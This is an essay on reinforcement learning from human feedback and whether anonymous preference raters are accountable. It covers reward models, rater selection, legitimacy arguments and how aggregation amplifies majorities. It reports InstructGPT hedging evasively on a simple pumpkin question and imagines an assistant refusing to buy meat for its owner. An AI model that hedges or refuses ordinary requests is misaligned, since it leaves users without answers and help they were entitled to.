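# Anonymous, unaccountable raters as a source of AI training signals

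## How strangers' ratings train an AI, and what accountability means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to write by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives a model fluency and a lot of knowledge, along with the bad habits of the people who wrote the text. In a second stage, called post-training, developers shape how the model answers people. Much of this work has relied on raters, who compare a model's answers and record which they think is better. Many raters are contractors who work through a data vendor, and some are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People who later use the model usually don't know who the raters were or why they made their choices.

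The standard way to train an AI on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a click to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI.

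Suppose a user asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and the model writes two answers. The first is that the pumpkin bursts. The second lists everything the outcome might depend on, without predicting a result. A rater reads both and picks the cautious one. The company records the prompt, the two answers and the choice.

The training record keeps little detail about each rating. Nathan Lambert, who wrote an online textbook on RLHF, explains in *Preference Data* that some rating forms let people grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but that developers generally reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. Some forms also have room for notes, which this record leaves out. The winner is only the answer the rater preferred of the two shown, so both may be wrong.

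The next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other, using a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

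Raters take no part in the reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. The click on the pumpkin answer therefore affects the language model only indirectly. Together with thousands of others, it shifts the reward model slightly towards caution, which changes how the reward model scores answers no rater has read.

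Something like this seems to have happened with InstructGPT. When researchers asked it the pumpkin question, it listed unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", and the raters may have rewarded hedging, which the reward model may then have learned to favour. This is a suspicion and not a measured effect, but it shows how hard it can be to say whose judgment a model's behaviour reflects, since the researchers wrote the instructions, the raters applied them, and neither group asked for evasive answers.

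A reward model trained on ratings from a few dozen people could memorise their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their raters into five groups and training on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. So most of what the models learned carried over to other raters, though the same company had picked all the raters with the same screening test.

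Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds a step between the rating and the reward model. When several people judge the same answer, someone has to decide how to combine their judgments, for example by majority vote. Most InstructGPT comparisons didn't need this step because OpenAI had only one contractor judge each comparison to save money.

This process has two common variants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The other variant uses an AI grader, a language model that compares or scores the answers in place of human raters.

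### Three kinds of rating

Records like these, called preference data, are a recent way for strangers' judgments to decide something for other people. Two older systems that do this are useful for comparison because researchers have had longer to study them.

| | Customers rating platform workers | Crowdworkers labelling text | Raters supplying preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Passengers, diners, clients | People doing small paid tasks online | Contractors; sometimes a chatbot's users |
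| What they record | A score, often in stars, for a person's work | A category for a piece of text, such as "toxic" | Which of two or more answers is better, or a score for one |
| What the record feeds | The worker's average, which can affect access to work | A classifier, such as one that filters comments | A reward model or grader, and through it a chatbot |
| Who feels the effect | The worker | People whose writing the classifier sorts | The chatbot's users, and others whom its answers affect |
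| Who pays the rater | Nobody | The firm or researcher who wants the labels | An AI company or its vendor; nobody, if the rater is a user |

The main difference is how directly the ratings affect people. If passengers mark some drivers down for their accent, the harm falls on identifiable drivers, and a researcher can in principle compare their scores and incomes. When crowdworkers label text, their labels train a classifier, and the person harmed is someone whose comment it removes months later. Preference data affects people even less directly. A bias in it may make answers to a certain kind of question slightly worse, which no single user could notice.

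### How much still rests on human ratings

By 2026 developers had several sources of reward besides human ratings, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much they still rely on those ratings. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes more than most companies about its Nemotron models, so they offer the clearest view, though other companies may do things differently.

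*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model whose main stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, which come from tasks that a program can check. A separate stage covered software engineering. RLHF came after both, to improve how the model follows instructions and what it is like to interact with. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the model's successor also combined verifiable rewards with RLHF. This fits Lambert's account in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that developers use preferences where no right answer exists, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

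Even in the RLHF stage, people rarely score the model's answers as it trains. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA first trained an AI grader to predict how people would rank and score pairs of answers. The human judgments came from HelpSteer3, a dataset NVIDIA had released, and from part of a public set of votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. NVIDIA also added synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data, so a single Arena vote can contribute to the training of more than one model. NVIDIA also uses Arena votes to evaluate models, and reported a preliminary Arena rating for Nemotron 3.5 Super based on 2,328 votes.

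People are also involved in the alternatives, though usually as authors rather than raters. Checkable tasks depend least on opinion, but someone still has to choose what to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check an answer does not settle those choices, since a developer may also care about style or length.

For open-ended work, developers increasingly write their standards down. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, a set of general principles that applies to every request, from a rubric, which lists what an answer to one particular request should contain. A judge, normally another language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted sum of the scores can serve as the reward.

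Surge AI, a company that builds training data, provides an example. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained the NVIDIA model separately on five sets of expert-built tasks. For software tasks, the model earned a reward only if its code passed every hidden test. For the other four sets, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged the work against a rubric or an expert's answer. The experts decided what a good answer needed, without having to choose between two finished answers.

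An important advantage of written criteria is that people can find mistakes in them. When AI agents audited the rubrics of one document-reading benchmark that Mehta and Chen used for testing, they judged 49 criteria to be broken and led the researchers to re-grade 27 more under a clearer instruction. With the corrections, the trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0%. An auditor can ask other people whether they share a bare preference for answer A over answer B, but there is no stated reason to test.

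Human comparisons can also influence training less directly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a language model writes the rubrics, and part of its reward depends on whether a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The resulting criteria look like explicit standards, but anonymous choices helped select them. *EnGRICH* (2026) requires more from people, using their written critiques to train AI graders. It measures how well a grader's critique agrees with the human one, so the reasons count as well as the verdict.

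Human ratings probably supply a falling share of the scores that models train on, while still setting much of the standard for ordinary conversation. Each rating may have no less influence than before, because one set of votes can train a grader that scores any number of answers.

### What accountability requires

People often call raters unaccountable, a word that can mean almost anything. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition applies more widely. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

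The forum can be an individual, such as a boss or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. Consequences can be informal; having to explain oneself in front of television cameras may be enough. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would require only explanation and debate, but he argues that without the possibility of consequences the actor is only handing over information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic work, keeps the same structure in three steps: explanation, then questioning and judgment, then consequences.

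The narrow definition rules out several things that AI companies might offer under the name:

- **Transparency.** Publishing a preference dataset would give a forum something to examine, but somebody still has to do the examining, and somebody else has to answer.
- **Participation.** Recruiting raters from more countries gives more people a say beforehand. Nobody has to justify the result afterwards.
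- **Control.** Instructions and pay direct what raters do, without any procedure in which they explain what they did.

All three may be worth having, but a company could provide them all while its raters remained unaccountable in Bovens's sense.

People often confuse the complaint that raters are unaccountable with the complaints that they are anonymous and that nobody can challenge their judgments. Each of these problems can occur without the others. The referee of a scientific paper is anonymous to its authors, but the journal's editor knows the referee's name, can demand better reasons and can overrule the verdict if the authors object. The referee is therefore accountable, and the verdict is contestable, meaning that there is a practical way to have it reconsidered. A theatre critic signs her reviews and answers for them to her editor, but the theatre has no procedure for getting a bad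 review changed. Jurors in an English criminal trial sit in full view of the defendant. They are unaccountable, since they give no reasons and face no penalty for an unpopular verdict, but a convicted defendant can appeal.

Naming the raters would not achieve much by itself. Ouyang and colleagues thank InstructGPT's labelers by name in their acknowledgements, but a reader still cannot tell who preferred which answer and has no standing to ask.

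Anonymity can also be deliberate. The secret ballot protects voters from bribery and bullying by making it impossible to hold them to account for their choice. In Bovens's picture of a democracy, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters, who answer to nobody. Rating lacks some features of elections, which weakens the case for treating raters as an electorate that need not answer to anyone. Most of the people who must live with an election's result can vote in it, and a losing candidate can ask for a recount. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that their 40 contractors were clearly not representative of the people the model would affect.

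### Answerable to whom

Whether raters count as accountable also depends on which forum is meant. Paid raters are often closely supervised. Coyne describes how designers can test raters against gold labels, which are answers the designers fixed in advance, and may drop those who depart from them too often. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Lambert describes a typical contract of around $500,000, in which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early data.

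This is accountability to the employer, and even here raters often have little chance to explain their judgments. A rater who is judged to have missed too many gold labels may lose the work without being asked why, even if they had a good reason for disagreeing.

Accountability to those affected would mean having to answer to the driver whose average rating fell, the commenter whose post disappeared or the chatbot user who got an evasive reply. It is hard to find any such accountability for preference data. The user does not know the rater, and Lambert notes that people outside the lab normally never see the raters' instructions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that an outside researcher can probe a closed chatbot for faults but not a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next system.

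The two kinds of accountability can conflict. If raters rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to be humble, they served their employer well but the person asking about pumpkins badly, and closer supervision would have made this worse. Customers who rate drivers have no employer to satisfy and are accountable in neither way, yet they are part of the forum that judges the driver. The driver faces the consequences and may get no chance to explain the late arrival.

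The individual rater may not be the right person to hold to account, though. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's actions that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible, and conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". One remedy is to treat the organisation as a single actor and let it assign blame internally. That seems fairer to a contractor who made a few hundred choices under someone else's instructions, and it keeps the rater anonymous. The company can reasonably be expected to explain whom it hired, what it told them and how it combined their answers.

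A developer cannot explain why a particular rater preferred a particular answer if it never recorded a reason. Reusing data makes this harder. The grader for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* was a version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on HelpSteer3's human judgments, and part of the data for the RLHF stage came from visitors to Arena. NVIDIA could answer for choosing this grader and data, but it could hardly say what an Arena visitor had meant by a vote.

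## What authority a rater's judgment has

A company's obligations when it uses ratings depend partly on what it wanted the raters to do. A rater who marks an answer as offensive might be applying the company's policy, reporting how most people would react, or deciding how the chatbot ought to behave. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely say which of these they want, although each calls for different raters and a different use of their answers.

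### Three jobs a rater might have

In Coyne's **extension** model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of answers themselves. Raters should judge as the designers would. A designer who disagrees with a rating has no reason to let it stand.

In the **evidence** model, raters know something the designers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or they may reveal what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. A pharmacist is a good source on the first question but no better than anyone else on the second.

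In the **authority** model, raters' judgments are binding because of who the raters are, even if the designers think those judgments mistaken, much as a parliament's vote binds people who opposed it. Coyne thinks nobody has this authority just by being hired as a rater. A group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by its judgments. He argues that a company can give away power in this way, just as governments do when they set up independent agencies.

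The table shows what each model implies. Its last row is based on Coyne's view that the developer bears all the responsibility under extension and shares it to some degree under the other models.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers do | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample of the public |
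| How to check ratings | Gold labels, or agreement between raters | Agreement between raters | Neither, since people really do differ | Neither, for the same reason |
| How to combine them | One verdict | Usually one verdict | Keep the proportions | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |
| Who answers for mistakes | The company | The company, and partly the experts it trusted | The company, and partly the people it consulted | The company, and partly the group it empowered |

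Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether miracles happen, and it replies that they don't and that people who believe in them are fooling themselves. The chatbot's developer asks ten raters whether the reply is offensive. Six say yes and four say no.

If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the company has to compare their answers with its policy. Suppose the policy lets the chatbot reject religious claims but not insult believers. The reply breaks this rule, so the four raters who accepted it made a mistake, and the company might retrain them or let them go. It can record the reply as offensive, because the disagreement was noise. Anyone who thinks the policy is too strict or too lax should complain to the company.

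If the raters are supplying evidence about a community, the four who did not find the reply offensive are as informative as the six who did. The company has learned that roughly 60% of people like these raters find the reply offensive, and dropping the dissenters would distort this finding. The most likely mistake is asking the wrong people, since ten raters from a secular city reveal little about how a devout town would react. Expertise would matter more if the question were whether the reply misstated Catholic teaching on miracles, and one theologian's judgment might then count for more than the other nine raters' combined.

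If the raters have authority, the company should ask them whether the chatbot ought to be allowed to reply like this. If they vote six to four against the reply, the company should follow that decision even if its staff like the reply. There was no correct answer for the vote to match, so a complaint would have to be about the procedure, such as that the sample left out a religious minority or that a narrow majority shouldn't settle the matter for everyone.

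Coyne recommends treating offensiveness as a question of evidence about a community. He would leave tone largely to the company and use the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. The miracles reply does not fit neatly into one category. A survey can show that 60% of people would take offence, but it can't show whether that is a good enough reason to change a reply that the other 40% think is fine, or who has the right to decide.

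In practice, companies have mixed the extension and evidence models. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, which is the extension model, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests they wanted independent knowledge too. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne reads this as the evidence model, although the researchers departed from it somewhat by discussing hard cases with the workers on Slack.

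Raters may not know which job they are doing either. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not by whose standard. When judging the miracles reply, one rater might think about company policy, another about religious relatives, and a third about their own conscience. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters often disagree.

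### The argument from legitimacy

Several writers have made parts of a more general case against unaccountable raters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Ratings shape the values of AI models, which affect a great many people.
2. People who have power over others owe them a justification.
3. Raters give no justification, and the people affected can't challenge their judgments.
4. So the influence that raters have on AI models is not legitimate.

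### Do ratings shape a model's values?

Recent experiments suggest that ratings contribute less to getting human values into AI than is usually thought. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states the usual view, that RLHF "remains the basis for getting human values into AI".

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The largest changes came during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points.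 That probability was close to its peak within the first tenth of the training.

Training on preference data afterwards usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found a likely reason in two popular preference datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers tended to take the same stance and differ in length or tone. When they built pairs with opposite stances, DPO changed the models' stances considerably. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, still barely changed them, probably because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

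The changes from ordinary preference data were not always small, though. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback, one of the two popular datasets, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with a third method. UltraFeedback contains judgments by AI models, while the other dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, records human choices.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in commercial models and described it in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only undergone pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating. The researchers warned against assuming this holds for other companies' models.

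Raters who compare answers may therefore influence how a model talks more than what it favours. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a chatbot can deny that miracles happen without insulting anyone, so the reply in the example offends people by its manner.

Old ratings can also influence the examples that later models imitate. The WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues think that GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers explains why models trained on WildChat became more neutral. If that tendency came from GPT-3.5's raters, they have influenced models whose developers never hired them.

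### Does this influence need justifying?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot shape yours. He thinks such power always needs justifying, because it puts people's freedom at risk, makes them unequal and leaves them with less control over their shared lives. To be justified, in his view, power must produce good results, be held by the right people and be used in the right way, which includes following public rules and letting others challenge decisions.

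To show that it matters who makes a decision, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions and Joe may not. Joe might choose the same conditions, but the defendant could still object that Joe had no right to set them. Similarly, a person can agree with a rater about miracles and still ask why that rater's opinion counted in training the AI.

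The demand for explanation is weaker when less is at stake, and a single chatbot reply is rarely important. Lazar answers that small effects can add up. Whether a social media platform promotes one person's post hardly matters, but its policy for promoting posts can change public debate. In such cases, he thinks explaining the system is more urgent than explaining each decision. By this standard, a company doesn't need to explain every rating, but the public should be able to find out how it chooses its raters and uses their judgments.

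In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) set a stricter standard for complaints by focusing on coercion, which they understand as restricting what people are free to do. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its owner only if the owner can't easily buy meat some other way. Most preference ratings would not count as coercive by this standard, since a rude remark about miracles doesn't stop anyone from doing anything.

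The disagreement is over whether influencing what people read and believe is a kind of power that needs justifying. Preference data has its effect mainly through this kind of influence, so the argument against raters depends on Lazar's broader idea of power. Applying that idea to a chatbot with millions of users seems reasonable, though it would also cover newspapers and search engines.

### Do raters really give no reasons?

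Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare raters with judges. Both have to apply broad principles that sometimes conflict, but the law has developed ways to review and correct judges' decisions. A rater's choice between two answers doesn't show which principles they considered or how they weighed them.

Buyl and colleagues studied how raters used this freedom by asking GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting human rights. They then looked at the cases where at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. In HH-RLHF, human raters had chosen the answer that no principle favoured in 28.9% of these cases. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset, they had done so in between 14% and 20%, depending on what they had to judge.

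Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters were not working from this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. When GPT-4o chose between the answers itself, it went against its own reading of the principles less than 1% of the time, so the test favoured judges similar to GPT-4o. Some of the raters' choices against the principles were probably careless and others sensible, but nobody can tell which were which without knowing the raters' reasons.

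The same research shows how a company could explain its ratings without questioning each rater. When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF raters tended to put avoiding racism and sexism above being helpful or protecting free speech. A company could publish such a pattern and say whether it approves. Critics could then dispute the pattern or the company's view of it, though they still wouldn't know why any rater made a particular choice.

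Raters mostly give no reasons for their ratings, and outsiders mostly can't challenge them. Their judgments could still have authority, because someone else might be able to justify the ratings on the raters' behalf.

### Shouldn't the company answer for them?

The company is the obvious candidate to hold responsible for a model's values. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if those values coerce people, the person or organisation that set them is doing the coercing. Coyne sees an advantage in keeping responsibility with developers, because otherwise there may be nobody to blame when a model causes harm.

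This only helps the people affected if the company accepts the responsibility. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to have deferred to independent raters while keeping control. For example, it might drop the raters who objected to the miracles reply, then tell offended believers that most people liked it, using the raters as an excuse for its own choice. To answer the believers properly, the company would have to say which job it had given the raters and keep enough records for others to check.

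### Doesn't anonymity keep raters honest?

People sometimes judge more candidly when others can't trace the judgment to them. This is why most democracies have secret ballots and many journals keep their referees' names from authors. Similarly, a rater who lives where criticising religion is dangerous may not want their name attached to a vote for the miracles reply.

These comparisons support hiding raters' names from the public, but they don't support the other secrecy around commercial preference data. A secret ballot hides how each person voted, but the rules about who may vote and how officials count the votes are public. Outsiders usually can't see raters' choices, their instructions or how the company picked them.

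Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up litter, but has no way to prove that they are a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. His example suggests that a company cannot invoke the authority of a representative public for its ratings if nobody can check how it selected that public.

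Paid raters do not get the protection from bullying that a secret ballot gives voters, because the firm that can end their contract can usually see their ratings. The chatbot's users cannot see the ratings, but they have no power over the rater. If the aim were candour, hiding some ratings from the employer would make more sense.

Peer review is an even weaker precedent, because anonymous referees still have to give an editor their reasons.

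### Can one rater matter?

A single rater has little influence over a model that learns from thousands of judgments. This is a fair defence of the individual rater, and it is consistent with Coyne's view that a lone rater has no authority.

The comparison between raters and voters works less well when a company uses few raters. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about a fortieth of the judgments, a far larger share than any voter has in a national election. And since OpenAI normally had only one person judge each comparison, no other rater could outvote a careless or prejudiced one.

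Adding raters to a group reduces each rater's influence but not the group's. Much of the power then lies with whoever chooses the raters and decides how to combine their answers. That is normally the company, which is another reason to direct questions to it.

### Can't users choose another chatbot?

Steingrüber and Baum take this objection seriously. They compare AI to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which does not coerce its customers if they can shop elsewhere. In their view, someone who dislikes how one chatbot talks about religion can likewise try another.

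They identify two situations in which this defence fails. In the first, a single AI system becomes the standard way of doing something, which makes it hard to avoid. In the second, there are several systems, but they have much the same values. Buyl and colleagues found some sign of the second in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The three ranked the 21 principles in broadly similar ways, although DeepSeek-V3 gave more weight to being helpful. Training on the same public votes could make different developers' models even more alike.

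Choice also requires users to notice a difference. They can easily see that an assistant won't buy meat, but not that it has learned to be slightly more dismissive of one religion than another. And switching doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as a believer whose neighbours get their ideas about her faith from a chatbot.

### Would more varied raters solve the problem?

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that developers need a wider range of raters for accuracy as well as fairness. They draw on philosophers of science who hold that people's social position affects what they notice. In primatology, for instance, researchers long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males. This bias became apparent only after more women entered the field and paid attention to what females did.

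InstructGPT's raters came from several countries but were alike in other ways. Among those who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About nine in ten had a university degree, and none was 65 or older. González Barman and colleagues make four demands of developers:

- **Representation.** Choose raters with a wider range of values and viewpoints, through a transparent process that includes marginalised groups.
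- **Guidance.** Let a varied panel write the raters' instructions and monitor how raters follow them.
- **Feedback.** Let raters who disagree discuss their judgments and revise them.
- **Aggregation.** Build reward models that preserve disagreement, and experiment with giving more weight to raters who have relevant expertise.

The hardest question is which raters' values to exclude. González Barman and colleagues ask whether the ratings of a religious fundamentalist with sexist views should count. They think sexist and racist values should not guide the instructions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary, but admit this boundary would be hard to apply. When a rater departs from the guidelines, the panel may not be able to tell whether the rater made a mistake or holds a reasonable value that the panel overlooked.

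The case for more varied raters is strongest where raters supply evidence. Even one person from a small religious group might spot an insult that everyone else missed, so a varied group can be useful without matching the population. For their judgments to carry authority, the raters would need to be closer to a representative sample, and giving experts extra weight would fit awkwardly with the idea that raters speak for the public as equals. More varied raters also wouldn't give outsiders a way to object. The discussions that González Barman and colleagues propose would let raters challenge one another, but wouldn't include someone insulted by the finished chatbot.

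### Is public voting on answers democratic?

Some projects go further and invite anyone to take part. OpenAssistant, for example, asked volunteers to write and rank chatbot conversations to "democratize" alignment research. *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao, 2024) argues that such projects use the language of democracy but have little of its substance. Arena's visitors can vote, but they can't discuss the choice, form alliances or reject the question. The format suits developers, who can easily use the votes for training.

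The critique by sarin and Bao is also economic. Volunteers give their time and data to companies but get almost no say in how those companies build or use the models. The two complaints are in tension, as sarin and Bao acknowledge. Adding debate and dissent would make participation richer, but it would also mean more unpaid work, unless contributors gained real power over the systems they help build.

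Steingrüber and Baum think people often expect the wrong thing of RLHF, because it is a technique for putting values into a model and doesn't determine whose values those should be. A company could use it to apply the views of philosophers, its own staff or an elected assembly. Collecting votes is therefore not enough to make a model democratic, although a properly democratic body could use ratings to carry out its decisions.

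*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, observes that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. It adds that even a true majority can be wrong, since majorities have often supported discrimination. The paper also argues that explicit methods can be easier to contest than the unstated norms in preference data, an advantage that written rubrics share.

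Someone still has to write the principles, and companies have experimented with asking the public, but Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this settles whether the principles are legitimate. Any democratic procedure starts from assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. And if the public agrees only on a few vague principles, the company will have to fill in the details itself.

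## What averaging many ratings keeps and loses

A model learns from thousands of ratings, so some of the errors made by careless or prejudiced raters cancel out. This only partly answers complaints about those raters, because averaging makes other errors worse and can't recover information that the ratings never contained.

### When errors cancel

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that supports trusting a majority on yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. It applies if each rater is more likely than not to be right and the raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

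By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority judgment less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, raters who share a prejudice against a dialect might correctly recognise harmless remarks in it only 45% of the time.

| Raters on the panel | Majority is right if each rater has a 60% chance | Majority is right if each rater has a 45% chance |
|---|---|---|
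| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

A larger panel is better at cancelling random slips, which leaves the prejudice to decide the result.

A shared prejudice is easy to miss because it usually affects only some questions. If raters are right 65% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, each rater is still right 60% of the time overall. But a panel of 101 such raters is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if each were right 60% of the time on every question, and nearly all its mistakes concern one kind of question. Gold labels would reveal the problem only if they covered that kind of question and the designers didn't share the prejudice.

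The theorem also applies only when there is a right answer. When ratings are evidence of how a community reacts, as with the reply about miracles, the dissenters aren't wrong, so averaging has no errors to cancel.

### From a majority to near certainty

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so the averaging happened later, when training fitted a single reward model to everyone's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

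P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose 70% of them prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, to answer B, which mentions it. Training fits the gap between the two answers' scores to these choices. The best fit predicts a 70% share for A, which makes the gap ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

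How far reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot towards A depends on the penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap ÷ penalty). If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start, and the developer sets the penalty at 0.1, a common choice, the odds become e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1. The chatbot then leaves out the grant more than 99.9% of the time.

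Narrower majorities gain a lot too. If 55% of raters preferred A, the chatbot would give that answer 88% of the time. With a penalty of 1 and the original 70% majority, it would give A 70% of the time, matching the raters. Raters have no say in the penalty, but it helps determine whether the minority's choice appears in three answers out of ten or in almost none. Real training doesn't quite reach this ideal end point, but it shifts answers in the same direction.

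Following the majority would be reasonable if everyone had about the same amount at stake, but it can do more harm than good when the minority has more to lose. Suppose answer A makes 70 of 100 people better off by 1 each, because they have less to read, and the other 30 worse off by 5 each, because they may miss money they need. The gains total 70 and the losses total 150, so A is worse by 80 overall.

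If the minority lost only 0.5 each, A would be better in total by 55. As long as people choose whichever answer suits them, the record of winners and losers would be the same in both cases.

### Random and reversed ratings

If 20% of the ratings in this example are careless coin flips, they split evenly between the two answers, and A's share falls only from 70% to 66%. Raters who deliberately reverse their choices lower A's share more, and raters who always choose B lower it further still.

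| Source of the ratings | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Trained model gives A (penalty 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 20% random | 66% | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| 20% reversed | 62% | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| 20% always choose B | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |

The gap shrinks each time, but A still wins. The claim that errors cancel therefore holds up fairly well when the errors favour neither answer, but less well when they favour one. If the honest majority for A were 60%, coin flips would leave it at 58%, but the raters who always choose B would cut it to 48% and reverse the result. Real carelessness may not be neutral, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions.

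### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are three or more answers, ordinary preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

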